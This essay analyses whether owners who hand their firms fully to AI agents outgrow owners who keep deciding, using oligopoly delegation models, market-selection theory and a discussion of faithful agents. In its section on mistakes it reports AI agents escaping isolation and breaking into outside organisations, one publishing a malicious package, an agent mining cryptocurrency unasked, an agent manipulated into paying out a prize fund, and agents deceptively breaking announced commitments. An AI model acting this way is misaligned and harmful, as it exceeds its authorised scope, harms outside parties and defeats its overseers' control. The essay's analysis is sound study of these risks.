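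This isn't full delegation, though. The software changes prices many times a day under a rule that firms change much less often. The retailer's staff can still direct the software by deciding what the rule should be. Marta could likewise let the AI bid at once on every contract below €50,000 and keep her Thursdays for depots and livestock. She would lose fewer bids without giving up any decision she cares about.

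### Commitment

The idea that a player can gain by limiting her own choices goes back to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes. One way is to hand the decision to an agent with instructions she can't reverse. Economists applied this idea to companies in the 1980s. John Vickers, in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985), studied owners who reward a manager for profit plus a bonus on each unit sold. Fershtman and Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), studied owners who reward a manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. In both cases, owners who care only about profit can earn more by giving the manager a different goal.

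In a simple model, two firms make the same product. The margin on each unit, its price minus the cost of making it, is 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs. Firm 1's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. If both owners set output themselves in this way, each firm makes 4 units. The margin is then 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 16.

If firm 1's owner binds her company to an agent that values each unit sold at an extra 2.4, the agent maximises q₁(14.4 − q₁ − q₂). It therefore produces (14.4 − q₂)/2, which is 1.2 units more than the owner would, whatever firm 2 produces. Firm 2's owner knows this and cuts back, because the extra output lowers the price. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 5.6 units and firm 2 produces 3.2. The margin falls to 3.2, so firm 1 earns 17.92 and firm 2 earns 10.24. If both owners bind themselves to such agents, each firm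 produces 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52.

| Profits of firm 1 and firm 2 | Firm 2's owner decides | Firm 2's owner delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's owner decides | 16 and 16 | 10.24 and 17.92 |
| Firm 1's owner delegates | 17.92 and 10.24 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Firm 1's owner earns 17.92 by delegating and 16 by not delegating if firm 2's owner keeps deciding, and 11.52 rather than 10.24 if firm 2's owner delegates. The same is true for firm 2, so both owners delegate and earn 11.52 each, when they could have earned 16. Fanti, Gori and Sodini note in *The bargaining-sales-delegation game* that this is a prisoner's dilemma. It is also the clearest case for premise 1, because an owner who keeps deciding always earns less than one who delegates, even though the agent knows no more than she does and works no faster.

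### When a commitment works

The gain disappears if the owner can overrule her agent. Once firm 2 has settled on 3.2 units, firm 1's owner would earn 19.36 instead of 17.92 by reducing her output to 4.4 units. If firm 2's owner expects her to do that, he has no reason to cut back, and both firms return to 4 units.

The gain from delegating also disappears if the rival can't see the arrangement. If firm 1's owner delegates in secret, firm 2 goes on making 4 units. The agent responds by making 5.2, the margin falls to 2.8, and the owner earns 14.56, less than the 16 she would have earned by deciding for herself.

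A contract can sometimes work as a commitment even when rivals can't see its final terms. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that a hidden contract can't commit anyone when everybody knows both that the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract solves the usual problems between them. When those conditions fail, a hidden contract sometimes can. *Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) examines public contracts that the parties can renegotiate in secret. If the agents have private information, some of the commitment can survive, depending on how rivals' actions affect each other and the owners.

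Daniel has made no such commitment. He can reverse any contract, and his rivals probably don't know that he never does. To make one, he would have to give up his legal right to intervene, at least for a time, and prove to his rivals that he had. Fershtman and Judd thought rivals would learn a manager's incentives through repeated dealing, because firms rarely change their managers' incentive contracts. Rivals might learn an AI's habits the same way, perhaps faster if they license the same system and can test their own copy.

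*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents write down a private plan, announce an action to the other players and then act. The other players couldn't rely on the announcements. In the games with the most deception, the agents had already planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. The same model could always keep its word in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others didn't, which led to a gap in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

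Even a perfect commitment raises profit only in some markets. With n identical firms in the example above, the bonus owners would choose is 12(n − 1)/(n² + 1) per unit, which is 2.4 for two firms, about 1.07 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred. Fershtman and Judd proved in general that the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows, because no single firm's output matters much to the others. Marta and Daniel have thousands of competitors, so neither would gain much by binding the company to sell more. The result reverses if a few firms compete by setting prices for somewhat different products. Owners then want agents that keep prices high, because rivals respond by raising theirs, and delegation leaves the firms better off. Fanti and colleagues found that owners may not want to delegate if they must bargain with the manager over the terms. Owners don't have to pay an AI system a bonus,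 but its supplier may bargain over the licence.

Commitment may be worth most when combined with speed. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, modelled a firm whose algorithm reacts to a rival's price before the rival can change it again, and which can't easily change the algorithm. The firm threatens to undercut quickly unless the rival keeps its price high, and can then earn more than its share of what the two would make by colluding. With commitment but no speed advantage, most of the extra profit goes to the rival. These results are theoretical, and they too concern a pricing rule that the owner chose, so they favour committing one decision over handing over the whole company.

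Visible delegation can also make partners less cooperative. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans*, had 2,905 people play five short games about trust, fairness and cooperation. When players knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other person, they cooperated less, and expected payoffs fell by 6%. When they couldn't tell, there was no loss. Participants seem to have anticipated this, since they delegated 42% of decisions when nobody could see it and 38% when the other player could. An owner's commitment has to be visible to influence his rivals, but customers and partners may trust him less because of it. The experiment is almost three years old, and people may have become used to dealing with AI since then.

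The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes other experiments, in which delegation helped. In these games, a group loses everything unless its members contribute enough to a common fund. Groups did better when players handed their moves to a pre-programmed agent at the start, since the players couldn't change course in anger at someone else's stinginess. But the gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves.

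### What mistakes cost an owner

An owner who never looks at individual decisions discovers a mistake only when it affects the results. In one case that Brown and MacKay mention, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same book. One charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of changes raised the price by about 27%, until it reached nearly $24 million. Anyone who had glanced at the page would have noticed. The sellers probably lost only a few sales, but the same software could have bought something on equally bad terms.

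AI agents are harder to predict than a pricing formula, and other people can learn their weaknesses. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that AI shopping agents respond strongly and consistently to ratings, prices, the order of the options and small nudges. If a lorry dealer discovered that Daniel's system favours the first option on a list, he could put his most expensive lorry there.

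An attacker can also take the money. In November 2024 the organisers of a public contest gave an AI agent called Freysa control of a prize fund and told it never to pay anything out. After 481 attempts had failed, a participant persuaded it to send him about $47,000. The contest allowed this, but a company's payment system faces the same kind of attack from thieves. An agent may also misuse its owner's property without an outsider's prompting. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, reports that an agent in training used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency without being asked.

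The owner usually has to pay for harm the agent does to other people, too. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The sum was a few hundred dollars, but the same principle applies to larger sums. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites research finding that people behave less honestly when an AI acts for them, so delegation may increase the risk. An owner might profit from the dishonesty until a customer or the tax office discovers it.

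The most expensive failures so far happened at AI companies. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack ended on 13 July. An owner can't override actions he doesn't know about, and even OpenAI, which developed the agents, didn't establish that they were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

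Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations since April during badly configured tests. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These agents had been working on hacking exercises, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an agent that books lorries would do anything similar. They do show how much an owner can lose. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. OpenAI sells AI agents, and it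 gave up revenue because it couldn't trust this one to act without supervision.

### Where full delegation pays

At present, full delegation probably pays for small, frequent, easily reversed decisions that lose value within minutes or hours, such as updating a price or choosing a route. A person who checked each one would cost more than she saved. For these decisions L is low and t is high, and mistakes show up quickly in figures that somebody looks at anyway.

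No study has yet found that a whole company earns more when its owner reviews nothing. In the studies of negotiation, long research tasks and the office shop, people either helped the AI or might have helped it, and the worst losses came from agents that nobody was watching closely. For depots, acquisitions, large loans and anything that could end in court, an owner who reviews a few well-chosen decisions probably does better than one who reviews none. She can review some of them without much delay by using the veto window that Zhu and colleagues suggest, in which the AI's decision takes effect after a set time unless she stops it. She still directs the company under this arrangement only if she has time to read the decisions before they take effect.

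Several developments could make full delegation more profitable. If AI systems made serious mistakes ten times less often, review would cost more than it saved for most large decisions as well as small ones. Insurance against an agent's errors would have a similar effect, because the owner would no longer bear the whole loss. Waiting until Thursday would also cost more if most customers and suppliers used AI, as in Critch and Russell's production web. Contracts that an owner provably can't revoke would let companies make commitments they can't make now, though mainly in markets with few competitors. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) points out that AI agents also make it practical to carry out plans that depend on what others do, across many decisions at once, and that this can help firms coordinate without an agreement. Regulators may not let owners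 keep the profits from such coordination.

Premise 1 could also be false as stated while much of its effect remains. Suppose Marta can read 20 proposals a week. If her AI makes 200 decisions a week, she sees a tenth of them, but if it makes 20,000, she sees one in a thousand. If she picks the right 20, she may still earn more than Daniel and decide what matters most to her. But some of the choices that shape her company will be among the 19,980 she doesn't see, each too small to be worth her time.

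## How competition moves capital between owners

A higher profit won't make Daniel's company outgrow Marta's if he spends the extra money instead of reinvesting it, so Premise 2 is about growth. The *growth gap*, g, is the yearly growth rate of fully delegated capital minus that of capital whose owner directs it. Nobody has measured it, so any value for it is an assumption, and the evidence on returns gives little reason to think it is large today.

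### How fast the shares would move

Suppose directing owners start with half of all the capital that people hold, and delegating owners with the other half. If directed capital grows at a rate r, compounded continuously, each euro of it becomes e^(rt) after t years. Each euro of delegated capital becomes e^((r + g)t). The directing owners' share is then

e^(rt) / (e^(rt) + e^((r + g)t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(gt))

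The rate r cancels out, so a boom that lifts both groups equally doesn't help directing owners keep their share. It falls from 50% as follows:

| Growth gap | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 points | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 5 points | 22% | 8% | 0.7% |
| 10 points | 8% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

A gap of 2 percentage points moves capital slowly. If g is the gap and s is the directing owners' share, the share falls at a rate of g·s(1 − s). With a 2-point gap, that is at most half a percentage point a year, reached when s is 50%.

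But the gap may change over the decades. Part of Daniel's profit comes from winning contracts that would otherwise go to slower companies. As delegating owners come to hold most of the market, they compete mainly with each other, so the gap might shrink. In Critch and Russell's production web scenario, it would widen instead, because automated companies prefer to trade with one another.

### How the human share can rise meanwhile

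Suppose directing owners hold 40 of 100 units of capital, delegating owners hold 40, and the other 20 have no human owner, like state land or a university's endowment. For simplicity, only the delegated capital grows, at 5% a year compounded continuously.

| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Directing owners | 40 units (40%) | 40 units (24%) |
| Delegating owners | 40 units (40%) | 108.7 units (64%) |
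| No human owner | 20 units (20%) | 20 units (12%) |
| Human share | 80% | 88% |

The directing owners still have their 40 units, but if d is 1 for them and 0 for the delegating owners, the directed share has fallen from 40% to 24%.

The human share rises here because the 20 units do not grow. If states and universities also delegate and their capital grows at 5% too, the human share falls to 73% and the directed share to 20%. Under Premise 2, therefore, the directed share falls, but the human share could rise or fall.

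### Returns and saving

Ignoring taxes and outside income, an owner's capital grows at its rate of return minus the fraction of it that he spends each year. The growth gap therefore has two parts:

g = (delegating owners' return − directing owners' return) + (directing owners' spending rate − delegating owners' spending rate)

If Daniel earns three points more than Marta but also spends three points more, their capital grows at the same rate. If they earn the same and she spends two points more, his grows two points faster, even though delegation hasn't raised his return.

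Paul Christiano focused on spending in a 2014 essay. He began with a deliberately naive model in which whoever controls resources today also controls what those resources produce tomorrow. People who care mainly about the future reinvest nearly everything, so their share grows until they own almost all resources and the distribution stops changing. Christiano thought the model was plainly wrong about the past, because people have been the most important resource and no generation controls the next. But owners can keep control of machines and what the machines produce, so he expected the model to become more accurate once machines replaced human labour. He considered this plausible but far from certain.

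In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the economics of inequality. As long as production needs workers, extra capital raises wages and lowers the return on capital, and workers can become owners by saving part of their wages. If machines could do all the work, nearly all income would come from capital, and the wealth gap between those who persistently saved more and everyone else would keep growing. Trammell and Patel expect most of the world's capital to end up with people who start out rich, save nearly everything, take the right amount of risk, and can bind themselves and their heirs to keep doing so.

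The right amount of risk here is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes, which is the amount that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose an investor can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands her way 60% of the time. Under the rule, she stakes 20% of her wealth on each toss, and her wealth typically grows by about 2% a toss. If she stakes half of it each time, her average winnings are larger, but her wealth typically shrinks by about 3% a toss, because she has to double her money to recover from one loss. So an owner who makes her AI more cautious grows her wealth more slowly if it was following the Kelly rule, and faster if it was staking more than the rule prescribes.

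Saving and delegating are separate habits. Marta could reinvest every cent and still hold her Thursday meetings, and Daniel could live lavishly. Differences in saving therefore support premise 2 only if delegating owners tend to spend less. They might, because the surest way to stop heirs from spending a fortune is to give them no power over it. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that pass wealth down without letting anyone spend it quickly, and they suggest that an AI may be much easier to commit to a policy than a person. A trust run by such an AI could outgrow other fortunes even if the AI invested no better than a human trustee, and the beneficiaries would direct none of it.

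Trammell and Patel also expect foundations that spend slowly to own a growing share of wealth. No person owns a foundation, so this would lower the human share even if AIs owned nothing. US law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel think this would hardly matter if interest rates were many times higher than that. They are right that a foundation would still grow quickly, but the spending would still reduce its share of wealth. A foundation that pays out 5% a year shrinks by half relative to an identical trust that spends nothing in about 14 years, whatever the interest rate.

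### Owners who switch

Directed capital also becomes delegated capital when owners change their minds, as Daniel did in a single day. Suppose that each year the owners of 5% of the remaining directed capital switch to full delegation, and nobody switches back. The directing owners' share then falls from 50% to 30% in ten years, even if both kinds of capital grow at the same rate. A growth gap of 2 points without any switching would reduce it only to 45% over the same period.

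Owners copy what looks successful, so switching can spread even if premise 1 is false. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models how people choose between checking an AI's work and accepting it, based on how much they trust the AI, how many errors they notice, and how much effort checking takes. People who mainly want more output tend to stop checking. They then notice fewer errors, so they have little reason to start again. Hila argues that such habits can suit each person and still lower everyone's standards, unless institutions require some checking. The paper is a theory about people who use AI tools and has no data on how common the pattern is. But it fits Daniel, who stopped his meetings and now can't find out whether he was right to.

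Full delegation may also be profitable for an owner because other people bear some of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that companies that use AI without verifying its work keep the gains, while society bears the risk of rare disasters. It predicts that without better ways to check AI's work and proper pricing of liability, the result will be a "Hollow Economy" with enormous measured activity and little human control. If this explains part of the growth gap, a law that made owners pay for all the harm would narrow the gap.

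Switching is easier to reverse than growth. After a costly failure at a well-known company, thousands of owners might restart their meetings within weeks, but they would need decades to win back capital lost through slower growth.

### The theory of market selection

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition moves capital to the people who use it best, an idea they call the market selection hypothesis. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), pointed out that companies needn't know how to maximise profit for this to happen. Those that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, and others copy them. Milton Friedman argued similarly in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists can assume companies maximise profit, because those that behave very differently will tend to lose their resources.

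In financial markets, competition moves capital between owners because investors disagree, as Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) explain in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. Investors with different expectations buy different assets. Those with more accurate expectations profit when the events they rightly thought likely happen, and over time they take money from the rest.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) that investors who keep a lasting share of the wealth must end up with accurate beliefs, under certain conditions. The proof assumes that all investors are equally patient and that markets are complete, meaning people can buy a contract that pays out in any future event. It also assumes that at least one investor learns by Bayes' rule and gave the truth some chance from the start.

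Easley and colleagues show that an investor keeps a lasting share only if the total amount by which her growth has lagged behind each competitor's stays below some fixed limit. Suppose Marta's growth is 10 points below Daniel's in the first year, 5 points in the second, 3.3 in the third, and so on. Her yearly lag shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit, so her share eventually falls to nothing. This takes a very long time, and after a century she still has about 60% as much capital as he does.

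*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that if investors differ only in their beliefs, those with wrong beliefs can't survive in the long run, but its calibrations likewise suggest that the process is "excessively slow". We therefore can't infer much about the next fifty years from a theorem about who survives in the long run.

### When market selection fails

That paper also found that the result is fragile. If investors differ even slightly in their preferences, one whose beliefs are persistently and badly wrong can come to dominate the market. The outcome depends on how accurate investors' beliefs are, combined with their patience and attitude to risk. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, adds another factor, which is how strongly people judge their own spending against a general standard of living. Marta could therefore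 review her AI's proposals badly and still keep up with Daniel if she spent sufficiently less than he did.

Blume and Easley also showed that selection can fail in incomplete markets, where people can't trade on everything they disagree about. Marta's market is incomplete because nobody can buy a contract that pays out if keeping her depot open proves to be a mistake. A rival who is sure it is a mistake therefore can't win her money by betting against her, and she loses only what the depot loses.

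New owners can also keep an unsuccessful type going. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models a market in which newcomers with random beliefs occasionally replace existing investors and ignore what happened before they arrived. The investors never come to agree, the market doesn't favour accurate beliefs, and the largest fortunes come from bold bets that happened to succeed.

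A similar flow would stop directing owners from disappearing. Suppose 2% of all human-held capital passes to new owners each year, taken from both groups in proportion to their holdings, and half of it goes to people who direct. The directing owners' share then settles at about 29% with a growth gap of 2 points, and at 9% with a gap of 10 points.

Trammell and Patel give a reason to think the flow of new owners could stop. Most new owners today either save from their wages or start companies, and neither would be possible in the same way if machines did all the work and founded the companies. The remaining new owners would be heirs. Daniel's daughter, for example, might decide to hold meetings, unless he had put the company in a trust that prevented her.

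Finally, the most successful type can change when the world does. In Easley and colleagues' model, a Bayesian who has ruled out the truth, or who makes tiny errors in updating, loses to cruder methods that assume less about the world. Even a perfect Bayesian can do badly after a sudden shift. Easley and colleagues suggest following the Bayesian method while tracking how a cruder one would have done, and switching if the Bayesian method falls too far behind. Marta could similarly delegate more and take decisions back if results lagged.

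### If attention raises returns

*Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an economy in which owners who spend more time managing their capital earn a higher return on it. Each household divides its time between working for a wage and managing what it owns. A household that spends a fraction e of its time on management earns a return of p(e)·R, where R is the return on well-managed capital and p rises with e.

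Managing capital pays more when there is more of it to manage. If full-time attention adds five percentage points to the return, it earns an extra $50 million a year on $1 billion but only $500 on $10,000. Poorer households therefore earn less on their savings, run them down and end up living on wages. In the long run, a small minority holds all the capital and manages it full-time.

In Best and Dogra's model, inequality gets worse when attention brings less benefit. If full-time management adds only half a point instead of five, a household has to be richer before it is worth giving up a job to manage its wealth, so the owners who still do this are richer. Cheap funds and automated advice have the same effect in the model.

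This is the reverse of premise 2. Which one holds depends on whether an owner's attention raises or lowers her return when an AI has already done the analysis. Capital moves towards people who direct if their attention raises the return, and away from them if it lowers it. As AI made attention less valuable but not worthless, Best and Dogra's model would predict a few enormously rich people directing nearly all capital. The directed share would then be high, although most people would direct nothing.

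In Best and Dogra's model, owners can't sell or share their investment plans. This is an important limit because an AI supplier can sell the same advice to millions of people. The evidence for the mechanism is mixed. They cite Norwegian data in which richer households earned higher returns even within the same type of asset, and Swedish data in which most of the difference in returns seemed to be a reward for taking more risk.

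### Evolutionary models of delegating to AI

A few models apply selection directly to AI delegation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes one that supports premise 2. It is based on the common-fund games in which delegation had helped groups. In this model, players could delegate or play for themselves, and choosing a ready-made agent was the most beneficial strategy in the long run.

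Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, ask which kind of AI survives when people can choose between two. One can only cooperate, the other can also cheat, and each side sees which AI the other side has chosen. Some people like to cooperate with anyone who will do the same, and the rest are selfish, but nobody can tell them apart. Cooperators can make their promises believable by choosing the AI that can't cheat. But selfish people can also see that choice, and they use the other AI to exploit those who made it.

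For example, suppose two players who cooperate earn 3 each and two who cheat earn 1 each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose also that people who like to cooperate value a cooperative deal at an extra 3. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With the restrained AI, some of them can cooperate as long as they make up more than a sixth. But if they start at 40%, they earn about 1.3 per meeting on average, while selfish people earn 2.1. If higher earnings make a type more common, the share of people who like to cooperate falls to a sixth, where nobody uses the restrained AI any more.

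Hendrycks argued that restrained AIs lose because they give up profitable actions. In Ao and Wu's model the restraint is valuable, and it dies out because selfish people profit from it. The outcome can change if people are allowed to refuse to deal with each other. Everyone might then choose the restrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't, so that both types earn the same and selection stops. Hauliers can usually choose their customers, so Marta might be able to protect herself by refusing. But refusal doesn't guarantee protection, because selfish people still do better in some of the model's outcomes.

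Competition may also move capital away from owners with unusual wishes. In a model in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people are less likely to delegate the further their preferences are from typical ones. An owner who wants to keep a depot open in a small town may give up a lot by delegating, while an owner with typical wishes gives up little. If delegated capital grew faster, owners with unusual wishes would hold a shrinking share of capital, because they have the most reason to keep directing.

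### Equally good advisers

If everyone had the same AI, perhaps nobody's wealth could grow faster than anyone else's. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out a scenario in which AI does all the work, and everyone earns the same return because their AI investment advisers are about equally good. The economy may grow very quickly, but each person's share of the wealth stays roughly the same.

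However, Marta and Daniel already have the same adviser. Giving owners equally good advice removes differences in their software, but Marta can still gain or lose by rejecting some of it.

Returns might not equalise completely. Trammell and Patel expect people to get equally good advice only if they have equal budgets. A billionaire can spread the cost of research over more money and invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. Rich owners have these advantages whether they direct their capital or delegate to AI.

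More importantly, fixed shares of wealth wouldn't keep owners directing their capital. If every owner accepted the same excellent advice without reviewing it, no capital would change hands, and the share that owners direct would still fall to zero. The objection works against premise 2, but the conclusion could still come true just because owners switched from directing to delegating.

Astral Codex Ten also lists forces that might break up large fortunes, including taxes and large families. Many of them would do little to reduce delegation. A flat tax on wealth lowers growth equally for owners who delegate and owners who direct, so the gap in growth doesn't change. A 25% tax on returns narrows a 2-point difference in returns to 1.5 points. If Daniel leaves his company to four children and they all keep delegating, the amount of delegated capital stays the same. A tax that paid for grants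 to new owners could reduce delegation more, because some of them might direct.

### Directing a small part of a fortune

An owner can direct part of her fortune and delegate the rest. If she directs 5% and the growth gap is 2 points, her overall growth is lower by 5% of 2 points, or 0.1 point a year. Her fortune would then take ln 2 / 0.001, or about 690 years, to halve relative to that of someone who delegates everything.

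This assumes she keeps topping up the part she directs to 5% of her fortune. If she doesn't, that part shrinks to about 2% after 50 years, but she still ends up with at least 95% of what full delegation would have given her. Either way, competition over growth will hardly force a rich person to delegate everything.

If every owner did this, though, the directed share would be only about 5%. Each owner would keep her position, but the directed share would stay small unless owners could choose what to direct by its importance instead of its value. Suppose a few decisions about what an owner's companies are for account for half of her direction but only a tenth of the 2-point gap. She could then keep a d of 0.5 across her whole fortune while growing only 0.2 points a year more slowly than a full delegator, and her wealth would take nearly 350 years to fall to half of the delegator's.

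That calculation suits an investor with many holdings better than the owner of a single company. If most hauliers delegated, their costs fell by 2% of sales and competition made them pass the saving on to customers, an owner who still directed, with her old costs and a previous profit margin of 2%, would earn nothing. She would have to cut her costs or use her savings to keep directing, and she might not have 50 years to decide. The managers of a listed company could have even less time, because investors who expected higher profits from full delegation could buy the company and end the meetings.

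## Whether a faithful AI agent keeps its owner in charge

By directing her company, Marta has spent time, bid late and passed up profitable contracts that she didn't want. A faithful agent could solve the first two problems. If her system followed her wishes in every contract without her direction, she could cancel her Thursday meetings, bid as fast as Daniel and still have the company she wants. She would have delegated fully and kept control, so premise 3 would be false.

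She might even gain control. When her AI makes 20,000 decisions a week, she can review only 20. If the system pursues only profit in the rest, her d over those is 0. Suppose a better system tries to act on her wishes instead, and identifies them correctly three times in four. A yes-or-no decision then goes her way 75% of the time, whichever answer she wants, so her d is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 over all 20,000 decisions. In general, a system that identifies her wishes correctly with probability q gives her a d of 2q − 1.

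*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasts a slow loss of human influence with the sudden takeovers that people in AI safety usually discuss. Faithful agents would prevent a takeover by AI. They might also prevent the slow loss, because an owner who feared losing influence could ask her AI how to keep it and get honest, competent advice. Shareholders and directors like having power, so they would presumably take that advice out of self-interest, without any agreement with their competitors. On this view, it hardly matters whether people or AIs sign the contracts, as long as people decide how to spend the profits.

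Judging by the incidents of 2026, nobody can yet build an agent this reliable. But the four premises are meant to hold even if every AI behaves well, so the objection still needs an answer.

### Copying a rival's strategy

A faithful agent is of little use to Marta if her company becomes negligible next to Daniel's. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) set out what would have to be true for her to keep up. His assumption concerns unaligned AIs, which pursue goals people don't share. It holds that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous one. That strategy would gain them a similar amount of *flexible influence*, which they can later use for whatever they want.

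The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Likewise, if Daniel's system finds that leasing trucks and carrying medicines makes a company grow fastest, Marta's system can do the same and keep the proceeds for her. Christiano said he meant the idea as an assumption for the sake of argument, and he listed ways it could fail.

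Whether Marta keeps up with Daniel depends on how often she has to pay to make sure her AI is faithful. If this costs her 5% of her capital once, and their capital then grows at the same rate, her share of the combined total falls from 50% to 48.7% and stays there. If she has to check every new version of the system, and this lowers her growth by one percentage point a year, her share falls to 38% after 50 years and keeps falling. A continuing cost seems more likely while suppliers keep changing their models, but thousands of owners who license the same model could share it.

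Even if the assumption holds, Marta gets less than the objection implies. In a comment under his post, Christiano gave the example of an owner who asks an AI to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". An AI with that instruction will put the trucks wherever they earn most, whether she means to spend the money on a rail terminal, a hospital or a yacht. The depot closes, and although she keeps direction over the proceeds, her d over what the company does is 0 until she spends them.

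### Present wishes and considered ones

An owner can also be wrong about what serves her own goals. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, argued that this creates a conflict between obeying people and competing for them. People make many mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, and they may fail to understand a complex or subtle plan. An AI that defers to those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the person's real goals and pursues them with superhuman planning, especially if other AIs are around to exploit the errors.

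Christiano replied that he meant the AI should follow a person's preferences on reflection, roughly what she would want after thinking it through, rather than whatever she would ask for today. Such an AI could gather resources whose use she doesn't understand, because on reflection she would want them. Another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that people who have reflected disagree with their earlier selves about many things, so an AI that follows her preferences on reflection may well leave her unhappy now. Christiano answered that her actual preferences are what count, and that some idealised process of reflection is the best way anyone can hope to find them. He accepted that any particular process might fail, for instance by producing someone selfish and opposed to her present values.

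How much an owner directs depends heavily on which of the two kinds of wish her system follows. Suppose Marta wants to keep the depot, but her system predicts that after a year's thought she would close it. The system closes the depot, and would also have closed it if she had wanted it closed today. Her d over the depot, measured by her present wish, is therefore 0, although the system is faithful in Christiano's sense. A system that followed her present wish and kept the depot open would give her a d of 1 but cost her money.

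So the most competitive faithful agent can be one that ignores its owner's present wishes where it thinks she is mistaken. On many matters, though, she would still want the same thing after a year's thought, so her present wishes and her considered ones don't conflict. She might also decide on reflection that she wants to stay informed and have the last word, and Christiano counted an owner's wish to stay in control among the preferences that an AI should respect. But then she has to spend time on the company again, and Wei Dai's worry about competition still applies.

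### Cases the owner never thought about

Daniel had no opinion about pharmaceutical transport when his system moved into it, so there was no wish for the system to read correctly or incorrectly. It could infer one from what he had said about other things, such as how much risk he likes or whether he is proud of running a local firm, or it could ask him.

Asking the owner a question takes less of his time than having him review decisions. A single question, such as whether he wants the company to stay regional, takes a minute and could settle hundreds of contracts. Asking is probably the best answer to the problem of new cases, and a faithful agent would do it whenever a guess seemed likely to be wrong and the matter was important to him. But the agent has to recognise that the matter is important, and if he has only ever talked to it about profit, it has no reason to suspect that he would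 care where the trucks are.

Wishes also change after an owner has stated them. Suppose Daniel gives instructions once and never updates them, and each year there is a 5% chance that he changes his mind on any given yes-or-no matter. After ten years, a perfectly obedient system will still be doing what he wants on about 67% of these matters. That figure overstates his control, because his present wishes have no effect on what the system does. They are met only where they match his original instructions.

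### Limits the supplier sets

Marta doesn't train her system, so she can get only the recommendations its supplier has left possible. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, uses that term for the range of recommendations a system can produce. The supplier fixes this range when it trains the model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. A company that licenses the model can change the prompts and the workflow, and its staff can reword their questions, but these changes move the recommendation only within that range.

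Suppose the system chooses its usual option with probability p₀ when the case is put neutrally. To reverse the recommendation, the owner has to push that probability below one half. Park measures how far this is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distance is

½ ln(½ / p₀) + ½ ln(½ / (1 − p₀))

Getting the system to pick its usual option only half the time requires a shift in its behaviour (measured as KL divergence) of 0.51 nats if it normally picks that option 90% of the time, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. If the supplier's training allows a smaller shift than that, no wording of the request will change the system's usual recommendation.

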